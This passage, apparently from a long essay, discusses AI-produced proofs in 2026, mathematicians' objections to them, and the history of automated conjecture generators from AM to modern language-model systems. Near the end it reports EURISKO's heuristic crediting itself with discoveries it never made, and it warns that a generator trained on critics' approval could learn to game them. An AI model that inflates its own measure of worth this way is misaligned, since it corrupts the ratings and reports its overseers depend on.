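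The way the problem was solved fits the proxy argument, because much of the understanding came from people who were working on the listed problem before the AI system was used. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built singular flows out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, but the total force was no longer smooth when they combined the layers. Two AI-assisted projects appear to have overcome this obstacle, OpenAI's for Navier–Stokes and one by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for related equations. Fefferman was thrilled that the problem was solved, but he called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

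OpenAI's reason for choosing the problem also had little to do with fluids. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to evaluate a new model on all the open ones and a few other high-impact problems. When the model solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The company says its goal in releasing the result was to report on the progress of its models.

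About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt at the same time, and they finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first ones. They sent 2.7 million messages. People who spend years on a problem remember what went wrong and may use it elsewhere. Whatever the agents learned from their dead ends is in their messages, which would take a month to read nonstop at one per second.

The announcement came with a 166-page paper that, according to the Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide with a discovery. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, therefore deny that OpenAI has really solved the problem. They distinguish a proof in the logical sense from one that people can understand and use, and they think solving a mathematical problem requires the second kind.

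That may be too strict, since it would mean that Appel and Haken hadn't solved the four-color problem. It seems simpler to say that OpenAI has answered the question, if the proof is right, and that people don't yet understand the answer well.

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a version of the proof that Lean accepted. This is strong evidence that the proof is valid, but as Quanta Magazine notes, people must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the original question. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion piece published after November 20, still treats the result as needing to stand up to scrutiny. OpenAI says it does not plan to claim the prize.

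### What the Fields medalists wrote

Mathematicians had begun organizing before the announcement. A workshop in Leiden in September 2025 led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which its drafters published on June 2 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It warns of five risks from AI and had more than 1,500 signatures that month, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the drafters, worries that publicity about AI distorts the public's view of mathematics. His *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) describes the field's primary goal as expanding human understanding.

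Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a sharper declaration. Tao posted the text on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026) and explained that they thought the situation too urgent for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration. More than 7,200 people had signed by September 16, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

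The signatories write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. In their account, a solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until ideally they could teach them to students from a textbook. A rushed announcement leaves no time to isolate the new ideas, and without people willing to develop them, ideas that AI conceives "would never become fully alive".

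The signatories also fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy fertile ground. After a quick answer, mathematicians may lose their reason to work on the problem and never develop the understanding that the answer lacks. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 signatories, compares this to the difference between climbing Mount Everest and being airdropped on the summit.

Tao had not always been so worried. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, recalls that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier. On October 9, Tao went further in a Caltech lecture called "Math 2.0". He argued that solving problems is a means to broader ends, and that pursuing it blindly for its own sake is "now actively harmful" to the future of the field, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.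 Tao thinks the goals of mathematics used to be aligned, so he can consistently believe that concentrating on problems was harmless when people had to understand them to solve them.

People also argue about credit, as in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, and about who can afford these systems. But a properly cited answer from a free system could still fail to give anyone the understanding they wanted.

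### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, between the declaration and Tao's lecture, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI also reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so readers can estimate its success rate. If each family settles one problem, the model succeeded on roughly 9% of those it attempted.

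The total doesn't measure how much anyone wanted the answers. Bloom's website had 652 open problems at the start of September, so no more than about a sixth of the 4,000 could have been open Erdős problems. At an hour each, judging 4,000 problems would take one person about two years of full-time work, so whoever compiled them probably relied heavily on earlier lists and papers, or on software. If they relied on lists and papers, the results could inherit value from many people's choices, but most of those people would have chosen without knowing that a machine would soon try the problems all at once.

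OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that the others could contain errors. It has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, and mathematicians are still working out which of the rest are correct and important.

The Riemann claim of November 20 is even harder to assess. Nautilus describes it as a solution to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. The solution is roughly 250,000 pages long, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day, and people have not yet confirmed it.

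### Why some mathematicians disagree

Tim Gowers, who praised OpenAI's unit distance proof in May, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with a story that supports the signatories. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's assertion for cubes. He looked at the differences between successive cubes, and then at the differences between those differences:

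| Sequence | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

He eventually noticed that if you start with the *n*th powers and repeatedly take differences between consecutive terms, you always reach a constant sequence, and that the constant is *n*!. For cubes, it is 3! = 6. This didn't prove Fermat's assertion, but he understood the topic much better when he later met it in class.

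The story also counts a little against the stronger claim that early answers destroy the chance to learn. Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but the young Gowers didn't know that. A solved problem can still teach someone who hasn't seen the solution, which is why textbooks have exercises. The loss is more serious for professionals, because solving a problem again rarely earns them a job or a paper.

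Gowers's main objection is that the declaration presents understanding as the goal and problem-solving as the tool. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to understand, and solve problems because it helps them do so, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a very important means to that end. He thinks this mixture has been good for mathematics and doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians that their temperament is wrong.

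If Gowers is right, the first premise of the proxy argument is only partly true. People who mainly want to solve problems do have a solution as their goal, but they want to find it themselves, so reading OpenAI's answer may disappoint them as much as anyone else. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and his objection is more about what people lose than about how much they lose. He also suspects that most signatories worry less about what individuals understand than about what mathematicians understand collectively, and that worry doesn't depend on anyone's temperament.

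Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, is less sympathetic in one of the two responses that Proofs and Prompts published. He grants that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages and is more than any one person can fully absorb. They also routinely use theorems they haven't digested. On this view, a formally verified machine proof is another tool to build on, and having to interpret it may force people to decide what is worth understanding.

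He has a good point about usefulness, which is a different part of mathematical value from understanding. You can use a theorem without understanding its proof, as long as it's true. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, for example. Euler found 65 numbers that he used to identify large primes, and his list is complete if the hypothesis is true. If the 250,000-page proof is correct, it would settle such questions at once, even if nobody ever reads it.

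The Navier–Stokes result, that a singularity can occur, is less useful in this way. Quanta Magazine reports that such results have no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids consist of molecules. They matter because they reveal something surprising about the equations. More of the result's value therefore lies in understanding, which a bare answer doesn't provide.

Nguyen also argues that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. This is true, but the discovery is mainly about how difficult the problems are, and it doesn't give researchers who study fluids the methods they hoped to find.

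M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the signatories about understanding but thinks they are too lenient on mathematicians. For decades, universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers and results. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being efficient at producing it. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will improve so much at proving theorems without improving in other ways.

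Doğan's complaint about institutions, if anything, strengthens the proxy argument, because it shows that mathematicians were already using a doubtful measure. His doubt about AI's limits is a better objection, because the argument assumes a system that delivers only an answer. If future systems also produced clear explanations, people could learn from them, though they still wouldn't get the experience of looking for the proof. An explanation could have spared Gowers his hours of subtracting cubes, but he thinks he came to understand the subject by doing it.

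The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) objects in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* that the declaration gives no argument for its claim that the people in control of AI will largely determine whether it helps or harms mathematics. He draws a comparison with his own field, where he expects AI to bring enormous benefits that economists can't foresee, even if fewer of them carry the old ways of thinking in their heads. That may well happen in mathematics too, but unforeseen benefits are hard to weigh against particular losses that people can already describe.

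### When people digest a machine's proof

The argument concludes that a solution no longer guarantees understanding, but it doesn't show how often understanding still follows. Sometimes it does, as when people soon built on the model's ideas after the unit distance disproof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* cites this later work as evidence of the disproof's value.

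In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a likely singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Their simulated fluid was inside a cylinder whose top and bottom halves rotated in opposite directions. A later proof, which used computers to account for every possible error, confirmed that the singularity occurs. Córdoba remembers the 2013 work as the first really serious claim of a singularity. That work and later results persuaded mathematicians that the Navier–Stokes equations might also have singularities, and similar computer methods became the main approach to the problem.

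The computer in this case gave people a reason to change what they were trying to prove, and several years to do so, but it didn't replace the work on the problem. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa then succeeded with a different approach that didn't rely on computers.

There was much less time in September 2026. Buckmaster had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by August 22, and he called the first AI-generated proof he received from Alpöge the most horrendous he had ever read. They planned to write a more elegant version. When they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress, they released their papers early, and Buckmaster apologized that one of them could only be described as "AI slop". His case supports the signatories' complaint about speed, because they knew what a better explanation would require and gave it up to publish first.

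How well mathematicians can digest proofs also depends on how much they have to read. Nine mathematicians examined the 18-page unit distance proof before OpenAI published it. The Navier–Stokes paper is about nine times as long. To have nine experts examine each of October's 372 families, OpenAI would need 3,348 experts, or fewer experts with a lot of time.

Solving a listed problem is still a fairly good proxy for understanding if the proof is short enough to read and experts already care about the problem and have time to work on it. A well-chosen problem is more likely to interest experts, but choosing well doesn't shorten the proof or give experts more time. This may explain why the unit distance result went well while many of the later results are still unread.

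### The people who write the lists

The new systems are also changing what mathematicians work on. Noga Alon, a leading expert in combinatorics, has decided to stop working on Erdős problems. Van Doorn, an amateur, told Quanta Magazine that he could still do better mathematics than AI in 2025 but didn't know how long that would last. He wanted to finish his projects while they could still be his own, so in October 2025 he started on Problem 1102, which concerns whole numbers with no repeated prime factors. By early November he had made progress without AI.

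Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to get computers to prove theorems by understanding how people do it. Language models now prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, so the group has lost one of its main motivations, although Gowers still thinks the question is valuable. This is a small example of what the Fields medalists fear. Once a system had reached the visible goal by another route, people had less reason to pursue the understanding they had expected to gain on the way.

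Young mathematicians may be more exposed. According to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*, Tao described how a mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. He was relieved that she had published first. AI can also now solve many of the problems that advisers would have given to doctoral students. The Fields medalists note that they often choose such problems mainly to develop a student's skills. A student can still solve one of these problems, but the result will be hard to publish if a machine's solution is already online.

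These changes could affect the supply of new problems and the human judgment that AI systems have relied on. Willison quotes Tao's warning that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumor about someone's project can now set off a massive effort to solve the problem first. That gives people a reason to keep promising research directions to themselves, and curators can't list problems that nobody has shared.

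"Non-renewable" may be too strong, since anyone can pose a new question and a solution often suggests several. Bloom published his selection of 68 conjectures in August 2026, and First Proof's organizers still find colleagues who will contribute unpublished problems. Bloom's website has also kept growing, but most of its entries record what Erdős found interesting before his death in 1996, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that people are making more new judgments.

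It also takes time to learn whether a problem is good. Mathematicians trusted Erdős's judgment about unit distances partly because they had worked on the problem for 80 years and had learned more from each failed attempt about why it was hard and what it was connected to. A new question may be just as good, but if a system answers it within a week, mathematicians will have much less evidence of that.

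The signatories believe that years of training also teach people to formulate new questions. If so, a shortage of suitable problems today could mean fewer people who can pose new ones in 20 years. The evidence so far consists of individual decisions and warnings from people with a stake in the outcome, and it is far too early to observe an effect that would take a generation to develop.

A more immediate problem is the demand on experts' time. Tao told Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, that he was on a war footing, and she reports that he is doing very little mathematics. If AI companies need people like him to say which results matter, they are using some of the time he would have spent finding that out by doing mathematics.

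## Systems that pose their own conjectures

If AI systems solve listed problems faster than people can judge new ones, one remedy is to let the systems choose their own problems. Computer scientists have worked on this since the 1970s. A conjecture generator produces mathematical statements to be proved. Its designers can't rely on a curator, so they have to specify which of the endless possible statements the system should pursue.

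### Five tasks

When people talk about an AI system choosing its own problems, they may mean any of these tasks:

1. Picking a problem from an existing list
2. Choosing among variants of a statement
3. Posing a lemma or a conjecture
4. Making a definition
5. Setting a research direction

AI systems can already pick problems from lists, in a sense. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao calls them "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a job he considers too tedious and thankless for people. But a system that tries every problem on a list and keeps the ones it can solve is selecting them by how easy they are, and a curator has already chosen the list.

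Nearly identical statements can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove. For example, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always a perfect square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The natural way to prove this is induction, in which you derive each case from the one before. But knowing only that 1 + 3 + 5 is some square doesn't tell you that adding 7 gives another. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly *n*² is more informative and easier to prove. The proof takes one line, since *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)².

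Bloom had to make choices of this kind for his benchmark. Erdős problem 508 asks for the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colors. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but a question that asks for a number is not a statement to prove or disprove. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore replaced it with three conjectures, one for each number, of which at most one can be true. Such choices may be difficult for programs, since Gangloff found that measurable features of theorems were poor predictors of which version people had kept.

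A lemma can be judged by whether it helps prove a target theorem, but a standalone conjecture has no such theorem to test it against. Automatic provers have needed lemmas since the 1970s, because a proof by induction often depends on a statement that is not in the problem. Some recent provers built on language models also write lemmas that are not used in the final proof, such as special cases that help them find a plan.

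A definition can't be true or false. Mathematicians came to value Kummer's ideal numbers for the theory built on them, and in Gangloff's data, too, later use was the best guide to which definitions mattered. Research directions are even harder to judge early. Daniel Litt, an editor of Epoch's Open Problems benchmark, first heard about one problem in a talk in 2016, made no progress, and solved it in 2024 using, among other things, an ingredient that did not exist until 2023.

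Litt told that story in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt*, an interview recorded while Epoch was still designing the benchmark. He sees his job as understanding things rather than proving them, and he proves a theorem to test whether he has understood. Many theorems are therefore what he calls sinks, whose proofs show that somebody has understood the subject, while others are sources, which imply further interesting results. He says mathematicians "make friends" with a new object to find out what is worth stating, working through examples and special cases until they develop some intuition for it.

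On this account, finding the right statement is often the harder part of the work. "A lot of the most important mathematics is actually just making conjectures," Litt said, and he thought it was hard to get current systems to do this. He said he would be impressed by an interesting new definition, a good question, a newly conjectured phenomenon or the beginnings of a theory, none of which he had yet seen from AI. When he asked models for ideas about a deep open problem, the answers were almost always nonsense.

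His judgment of AI's limits has not always held up. In the same interview he predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem autonomously in the next ten years, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. But his view of AI's ability to find questions had changed little by then. In *Daniel Litt*, an interview posted a week before that announcement, Li and Litt (2026) discuss recent results that impressed him, but the summary still lists identifying the right questions among the things models struggle with.

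### AM's rules of thumb

The first famous attempt to automate this part of mathematics was AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s. Lenat, in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, describes how it started with about 100 elementary concepts from set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It worked roughly like this:

1. AM kept an agenda of small tasks in order of priority. Each came with reasons for thinking it worthwhile. One task was to generalize the concept of prime numbers, because primes had turned out to be so useful.
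2. The program took the top task and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These might find examples, define a new concept or propose a conjecture.
3. Other heuristics rated the results for usefulness and interestingness, which influenced what AM did next.
4. If even the top task had too low a priority, AM ran all its rules for suggesting new tasks.

The concept of a prime number could be found this way. One heuristic was to look at the inputs for which a function gives an extreme value. For the function that counts a number's divisors, 6 gives 4 (its divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6) and 7 gives 2. Collecting the numbers with very few divisors soon leads to those with exactly two, which are the primes.

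The same heuristic points to numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12. Lenat recognized that a program could get stuck studying them. He thought it wasn't clear that primes were interesting until you had studied them enough to connect them with other concepts, so a program can't pick out the good concepts without first studying them.

In one hour, Lenat's program AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers. It also rediscovered the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but didn't prove it. AM relied on examples because Lenat assumed that a program could form theories in elementary mathematics without proof.

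AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and found a cute application of it. If you have angles of 0°, 1° and every prime number of degrees up to 180°, you can approximate any angle up to 180° to within 1° by adding two of them. For example, 13° + 13° approximates 27°. This works because every angle is within 1° of an even number of degrees.

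Most of AM's other concepts were either well known or useless. For example, it combined a test for equality with the operation of adding something to a set, producing an operation that checked whether *x* equaled *y* and then put the answer, "true" or "false", into the set *z*. This is a legitimate definition, but no mathematician is likely to want it.

Human judgment entered at every stage. Lenat chose the starting concepts and wrote the heuristics, and a user watched the program run and could occasionally step in. Lenat later described heuristics as "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*. This fits the rule about extreme values well, since anyone writing it in 1975 already knew that primes had been worth finding. AM's results had a form of specified value, because Lenat had written down rules for what to pursue, but he had learned those rules from mathematics that people already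 valued.

### Why AM seemed to work

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program AM as a warning about how artificial intelligence researchers presented their work. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Readers who don't know exactly which rules led to a discovery can't tell how much of it was already in the rules.

Lenat disputed some of the details but strongly agreed with the moral, and only wished that his critics had dissected somebody else's program. He admitted that his published list of about 240 heuristics did not match the code. The program had about 150 rules, some of them very large, and the list was longer because he had split up several blocks of code when he described them. He also said that the list did not bring out one source of AM's power, which was that the program, itself written in Lisp, wrote tiny pieces of Lisp code and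 tested what they did.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, took up this point in the same year. Part of the answer was that Lisp is close to elementary mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another program that means something. A test for whether two lists are equal is a good example:

1. Check that the first items are equal.
2. Check that the remaining lists are equal, by applying the same test to them.

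If you delete the first step, the test removes one item from each list until the lists run out. It then checks only whether the lists have the same length, so it accepts (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*x*, *y*, *z*). If you treat all lists of the same length as one object, you have the natural numbers. The random deletion produced one of the most important ideas in mathematics only because of how somebody had written the test.

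Lenat had meanwhile built a successor, EURISKO, to address what he saw as AM's main limitation. AM could find new concepts but not new heuristics for studying them, so it ran out of useful heuristics as it moved away from set theory. EURISKO treated heuristics as concepts too, which it could change and evaluate. But Lenat explained in *EURISKO* that the changes that had worked well on short mathematical definitions produced mostly useless rules when applied to heuristics. A heuristic was a much longer piece of code, and deleting a random part usually broke it. Lenat had to redesign the language for writing heuristics before small changes could produce meaningful rules.

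EURISKO also showed that a program that can influence its own measure of worth may inflate it. One of its new heuristics looked for discoveries that already had high ratings and added its own name to their lists of creators. The heuristic soon had almost the highest possible rating without having discovered anything.

EURISKO's best-known success was outside mathematics. In 1981 it helped Lenat design a fleet that won a national tournament in a science-fiction war game. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit, since he had steered the search and weeded out bad ideas.

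Lenat originally attributed AM's success to its heuristics, but the later explanation gave much of the credit to Lisp. In an online discussion in 1987, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called AM a success because its behavior was interesting and new, but a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. Such studies could, for example, have removed groups of heuristics or rewritten the starting concepts in a less convenient form to see which discoveries AM still made. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the promise of AM had not been borne out, since "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

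Lenat and Brown themselves eventually asked "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. AM had a piece of code that picked out 2, 3, 5 and 7. People recognized it as the definition of prime numbers and knew about the 2,000 years of mathematics that made the definition valuable.

### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed at the University of Houston in the 1980s, generated conjectures about inequalities between numerical properties of networks. Fajtlowicz circulated the conjectures, and several well-known mathematicians worked on them.

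One of Graffiti's early conjectures was that in a connected network, the independence number is at least the average distance between two points, counted in steps along the lines. The independence number is the largest number of points you can choose so that no two of them are joined. In a path of four points, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the average is about 1.67, and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988. Both properties were already known, but the link between them was new and simple enough to make people curious.

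A program can produce such inequalities by the thousand, so Fajtlowicz needed a way to throw most of them out. His most influential filter was the Dalmatian rule. Suppose you want upper bounds on some property. The program stores a collection of example networks and keeps a bound only if

- it holds for every stored example, and
- for at least one stored example, it is better than all the other bounds that the program has kept.

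This example applies the rule to three small networks and three upper bounds on the independence number, where *n* is the number of points. The matching number is the largest number of lines you can choose without any two sharing a point. The minimum degree is the smallest number of lines that meet at any point.

| | Triangle | 5-cycle | 4-point path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 2 | 2 |
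| *n* − 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| *n* − matching number | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| *n* − minimum degree | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the program considers the bounds in this order, it proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps *n* − 1, which is never too small and has no competition yet.
2. It keeps *n* minus the matching number, which is better for the 5-cycle and the path. Now *n* − 1 isn't the best bound for any of the networks, so the program drops it.
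3. It keeps *n* minus the minimum degree, which is better for the triangle. The matching bound stays, because it is still the best for the path.

Both surviving bounds are true for all networks. An independent set can contain at most one end of each line in a matching, so it leaves out at least one point per line. It also leaves out all the neighbors of any point it contains, and each point has at least as many neighbors as the minimum degree.

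The rule also determines what the program looks for next. The surviving bounds are exact for the triangle and the path, so a new bound must give less than 3 for the 5-cycle. One candidate is *n*/2, which gives 1.5 for the triangle, 2.5 for the 5-cycle and 2 for the path. It holds for all three networks and is the best bound so far for the 5-cycle, so the program keeps it. The matching bound is now only tied for best on the path, so the program drops it.

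The bound *n*/2 is false in general. If you join one central point to three others, you get a network with four points and an independence number of 3, but *n*/2 is only 2. The program replaced a theorem with a false conjecture because its collection had no counterexample. Once somebody adds this network, *n*/2 fails and the matching bound qualifies again.

Fajtlowicz chose the properties that the program could combine. The Dalmatian rule then sorted the resulting conjectures well, because it rejected any bound that added nothing to the others. Other mathematicians supplied counterexamples, which improved the program's collection, and decided which of the surviving conjectures deserved a proof.

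However, a bound can add something to the others without being interesting. One example is *n* minus the matching number, with 1 more subtracted if the network is a 5-cycle. This bound is true and gives the exact value, 2, for the 5-cycle, so it satisfies the rule and would replace the ordinary matching bound. Yet it adds nothing to that bound except a fact the program had already stored. Graffiti's designer could prevent this by not giving the program a test for 5-cycles, but then his choice of vocabulary, rather than the rule, would exclude the bound.

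### HR and its machine-made numbers

Simon Colton and his colleagues at Edinburgh developed HR in the late 1990s and named it after the number theorists Hardy and Ramanujan. Like AM, it defined concepts as well as making conjectures, but its methods were much easier to inspect. HR had a small set of general production rules, which built new definitions from old ones, and several explicit measures of interestingness. These included how complicated a definition was, how many of the stored examples it applied to, and how different it was from existing concepts. The user could set the weight of each measure.

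HR's best-known invention takes only a few steps to derive:

1. Start with the concept of a divisor.
2. Count the divisors of each number.
3. Ask which numbers are divisible by that count.

Colton called a number refactorable if it is divisible by the number of divisors it has. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors and 6 divides 12, while 10 has four divisors and isn't divisible by 4. The refactorable numbers up to 12 are 1, 2, 8, 9 and 12. Colton submitted the sequence to the encyclopedia of integer sequences. It later turned out that the mathematicians Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined these numbers in 1990 under another name.

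Refactorable numbers have at least one pleasing property, which is that the odd ones are all perfect squares. The count of a refactorable number's divisors is itself one of those divisors, and an odd number has only odd divisors, so an odd refactorable number has an odd count. Divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 5 for 15, unless one is paired with itself, as 3 is for 9. An odd count therefore means the number is a square.

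HR made conjectures by comparing examples. If two definitions matched the same stored examples, it conjectured that they were equivalent, and if a definition matched no stored examples, it conjectured that nothing satisfied it. It then passed its conjectures to separate programs that searched for proofs and counterexamples. This was an advance on AM, which had no way to prove its conjectures.

Even with these measures, HR still needed human judgment. A user who gave a lot of weight to simplicity got different mathematics from one who preferred novelty, and nothing in the program determined who was right. People also chose the starting concepts and picked refactorable numbers out of a much larger output. Two mathematicians had independently thought of the same definition, which is some evidence that it was a natural one, but the concept hasn't become important.

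### Conjectures that are just hard enough

Recent conjecture generators use language models, and most of them, according to Gangloff, rely on a single criterion. One criterion is that a conjecture should be barely provable, meaning that the system can prove it but only with difficulty. Gabriel Poesia and colleagues used this idea in *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). They gave their system only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory, and no theorems that people had written. It then repeated a cycle:

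1. A language model proposes conjectures in a formal language that rules out meaningless ones.
2. The same model guides a search for their proofs.
3. The system trains on the proofs it finds, and also on other statements that it happened to prove along the way.
4. It learns to propose conjectures that are harder for it but still within reach.

After several rounds, the system proposed harder conjectures and proved more of them. It also got better at proving theorems from human sources, which it had not seen in training.

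Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma applied a similar idea on a larger scale in *STP* (2025). A single language model both proposes conjectures and tries to prove them in Lean. It then trains on the conjectures it proved in only a small share of its attempts, so that it learns to propose more like them. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method.

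These results are good evidence that barely provable conjectures make useful exercises. NVIDIA's developers had filtered contest problems for a similar middle range of difficulty, and a conjecture generator can keep supplying new problems in that range. But the researchers measured success by how many theorems the system could prove, which doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the conjectures.

Barely provable conjectures that nobody would want are easy to construct. One can give the system, in scrambled order, the facts that *A*₁ implies *A*₂, *A*₂ implies *A*₃, and so on up to *A*₄₀, and ask it to prove that *A*₁ implies *A*₄₀. If the prover usually succeeds, one can lengthen the chain to 80 statements or 800, until it succeeds only occasionally and the conjecture is just hard enough. Requiring conjectures to be barely provable also rules out every important conjecture that the system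 can't yet prove, including the ones mathematicians are most eager to settle.

Poesia and colleagues came close to removing people from the choice of problems, but people still selected the axioms. The group axioms were a great discovery, since it took mathematicians a long time to find that these few conditions cover an enormous range of situations. Dong and Ma relied on people more directly, because their system starts from existing statements, such as those in LeanWorkbook, and proposes related ones. The LeanWorkbook statements come largely from contest problems that people discussed online, so the system's conjectures are partly variations on what competition juries and enthusiasts liked.

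### Long proofs of short statements

Patel and colleagues (2026) use a different criterion, the ratio of a proof's length to the length of its statement. This favors short statements with long proofs, a combination that mathematicians often admire. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line, but its proof takes well over 100 pages. A trivial consequence of a definition scores badly because its proof is short, and so does a statement that looks complicated only because it is long.

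The claim that the millionth decimal digit of π is 1 is short and true. Writing out every step of the calculation makes the proof enormous, so the claim scores very well on this ratio. But the proof gives no reason for the digit beyond the arithmetic, and a similar claim exists for every other digit. Ranking by this ratio alone would again produce many claims like the 810,000 products, but with better scores.

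The ratio also depends on what counts as a step. In Lean, a proof can have the kernel run a calculation, so one line of text may involve a huge amount of arithmetic. The same theorem can rank near the top or the bottom depending on whether you count the text or the operations. The ratio also depends on which proof you measure, since a clumsy proof scores higher than a beautiful short one. The Erdős–Sós conjecture presumably had a higher expected ratio before Astra found its short proof.

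Some great theorems would do badly from the start because their proofs are so short. Georg Cantor proved that no set's members can be paired with its subsets so that every subset gets a partner. Suppose they could, and consider the collection of members that don't belong to their own partners. This collection is a subset, so it has a partner *x*. But then *x* belongs to the collection exactly when it doesn't, which is a contradiction. The proof is hardly longer than a careful statement of the theorem, yet the theorem implies that there are infinitely many sizes of infinity.

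The ratio is appealing partly because it needs no human ratings, but people still affect it through the definitions a statement uses. A statement is short if somebody has already defined the right terms, and mathematicians generally define terms for things they expect to discuss again.

### Searching for a measure

Designers can have a program search for a formula instead of choosing one themselves. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, a 2025 paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, sets up an environment in which a system can define concepts, make conjectures and try to prove them, much as HR did. The system uses a measure of interestingness to choose what to work on next. A language model writes these measures as short programs, the researchers test how well the system explores with each one, and the model revises and combines the better ones. In elementary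 number theory and finite fields, the resulting measures did better than hand-written ones.

EURISKO was also designed to improve its own rules for choosing what to explore. A language model has an advantage over EURISKO's random changes because it was trained on a lot of code and rarely writes complete gibberish. But the search still needs a way to tell which measures are better, and Gangloff notes that Tsoukalas and colleagues used a single criterion, the production of concepts.

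A system can produce any number of concepts without learning much. For example, it could define the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 2, then those that leave remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and so on. Each definition is new and has infinitely many examples. A designer can instead count only concepts on a curated list of those that people consider worthwhile. This gives the system a sensible goal, but the goal is to rediscover the list, so a valuable concept that nobody has thought of gets no credit.

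### Asking another model

The remaining approach is to ask other language models whether a conjecture is interesting. *Moonshine*, by Chen and Jiang (2026), is an autonomous research agent that focuses on generating conjectures and relies on other models, called critic agents, to judge them. A critic can object that a conjecture is trivial, vague or already known, much as a mathematician does when a colleague suggests a problem. Formulas can't easily detect these faults.

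A critic can still be wrong about all of these things. The identity from *Flood and Harvest* looks impressive because it contains the Gamma function and the golden ratio, but it reduces to 1 + 1 = 2. A critic that judged it by the functions and constants in it would approve. A careful critic would simplify it first, so this example may not fool a strong model for long. A reworded version of an obscure theorem is harder to guard against. The critic may recognize that it resembles good mathematics but not that somebody has already proved it, as happened to Barreto and Price with problem 333.

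Using several critics helps only if they make different mistakes. Litt observed that a few leading models tend to solve many of the same problems, whereas mathematicians vary much more in how they think. If the models' tastes are equally similar, ten critics may be little more useful than one. A generator trained on the critics' approval could also learn to write conjectures that sound important, just as one of EURISKO's heuristics came to be credited with discoveries it hadn't made.

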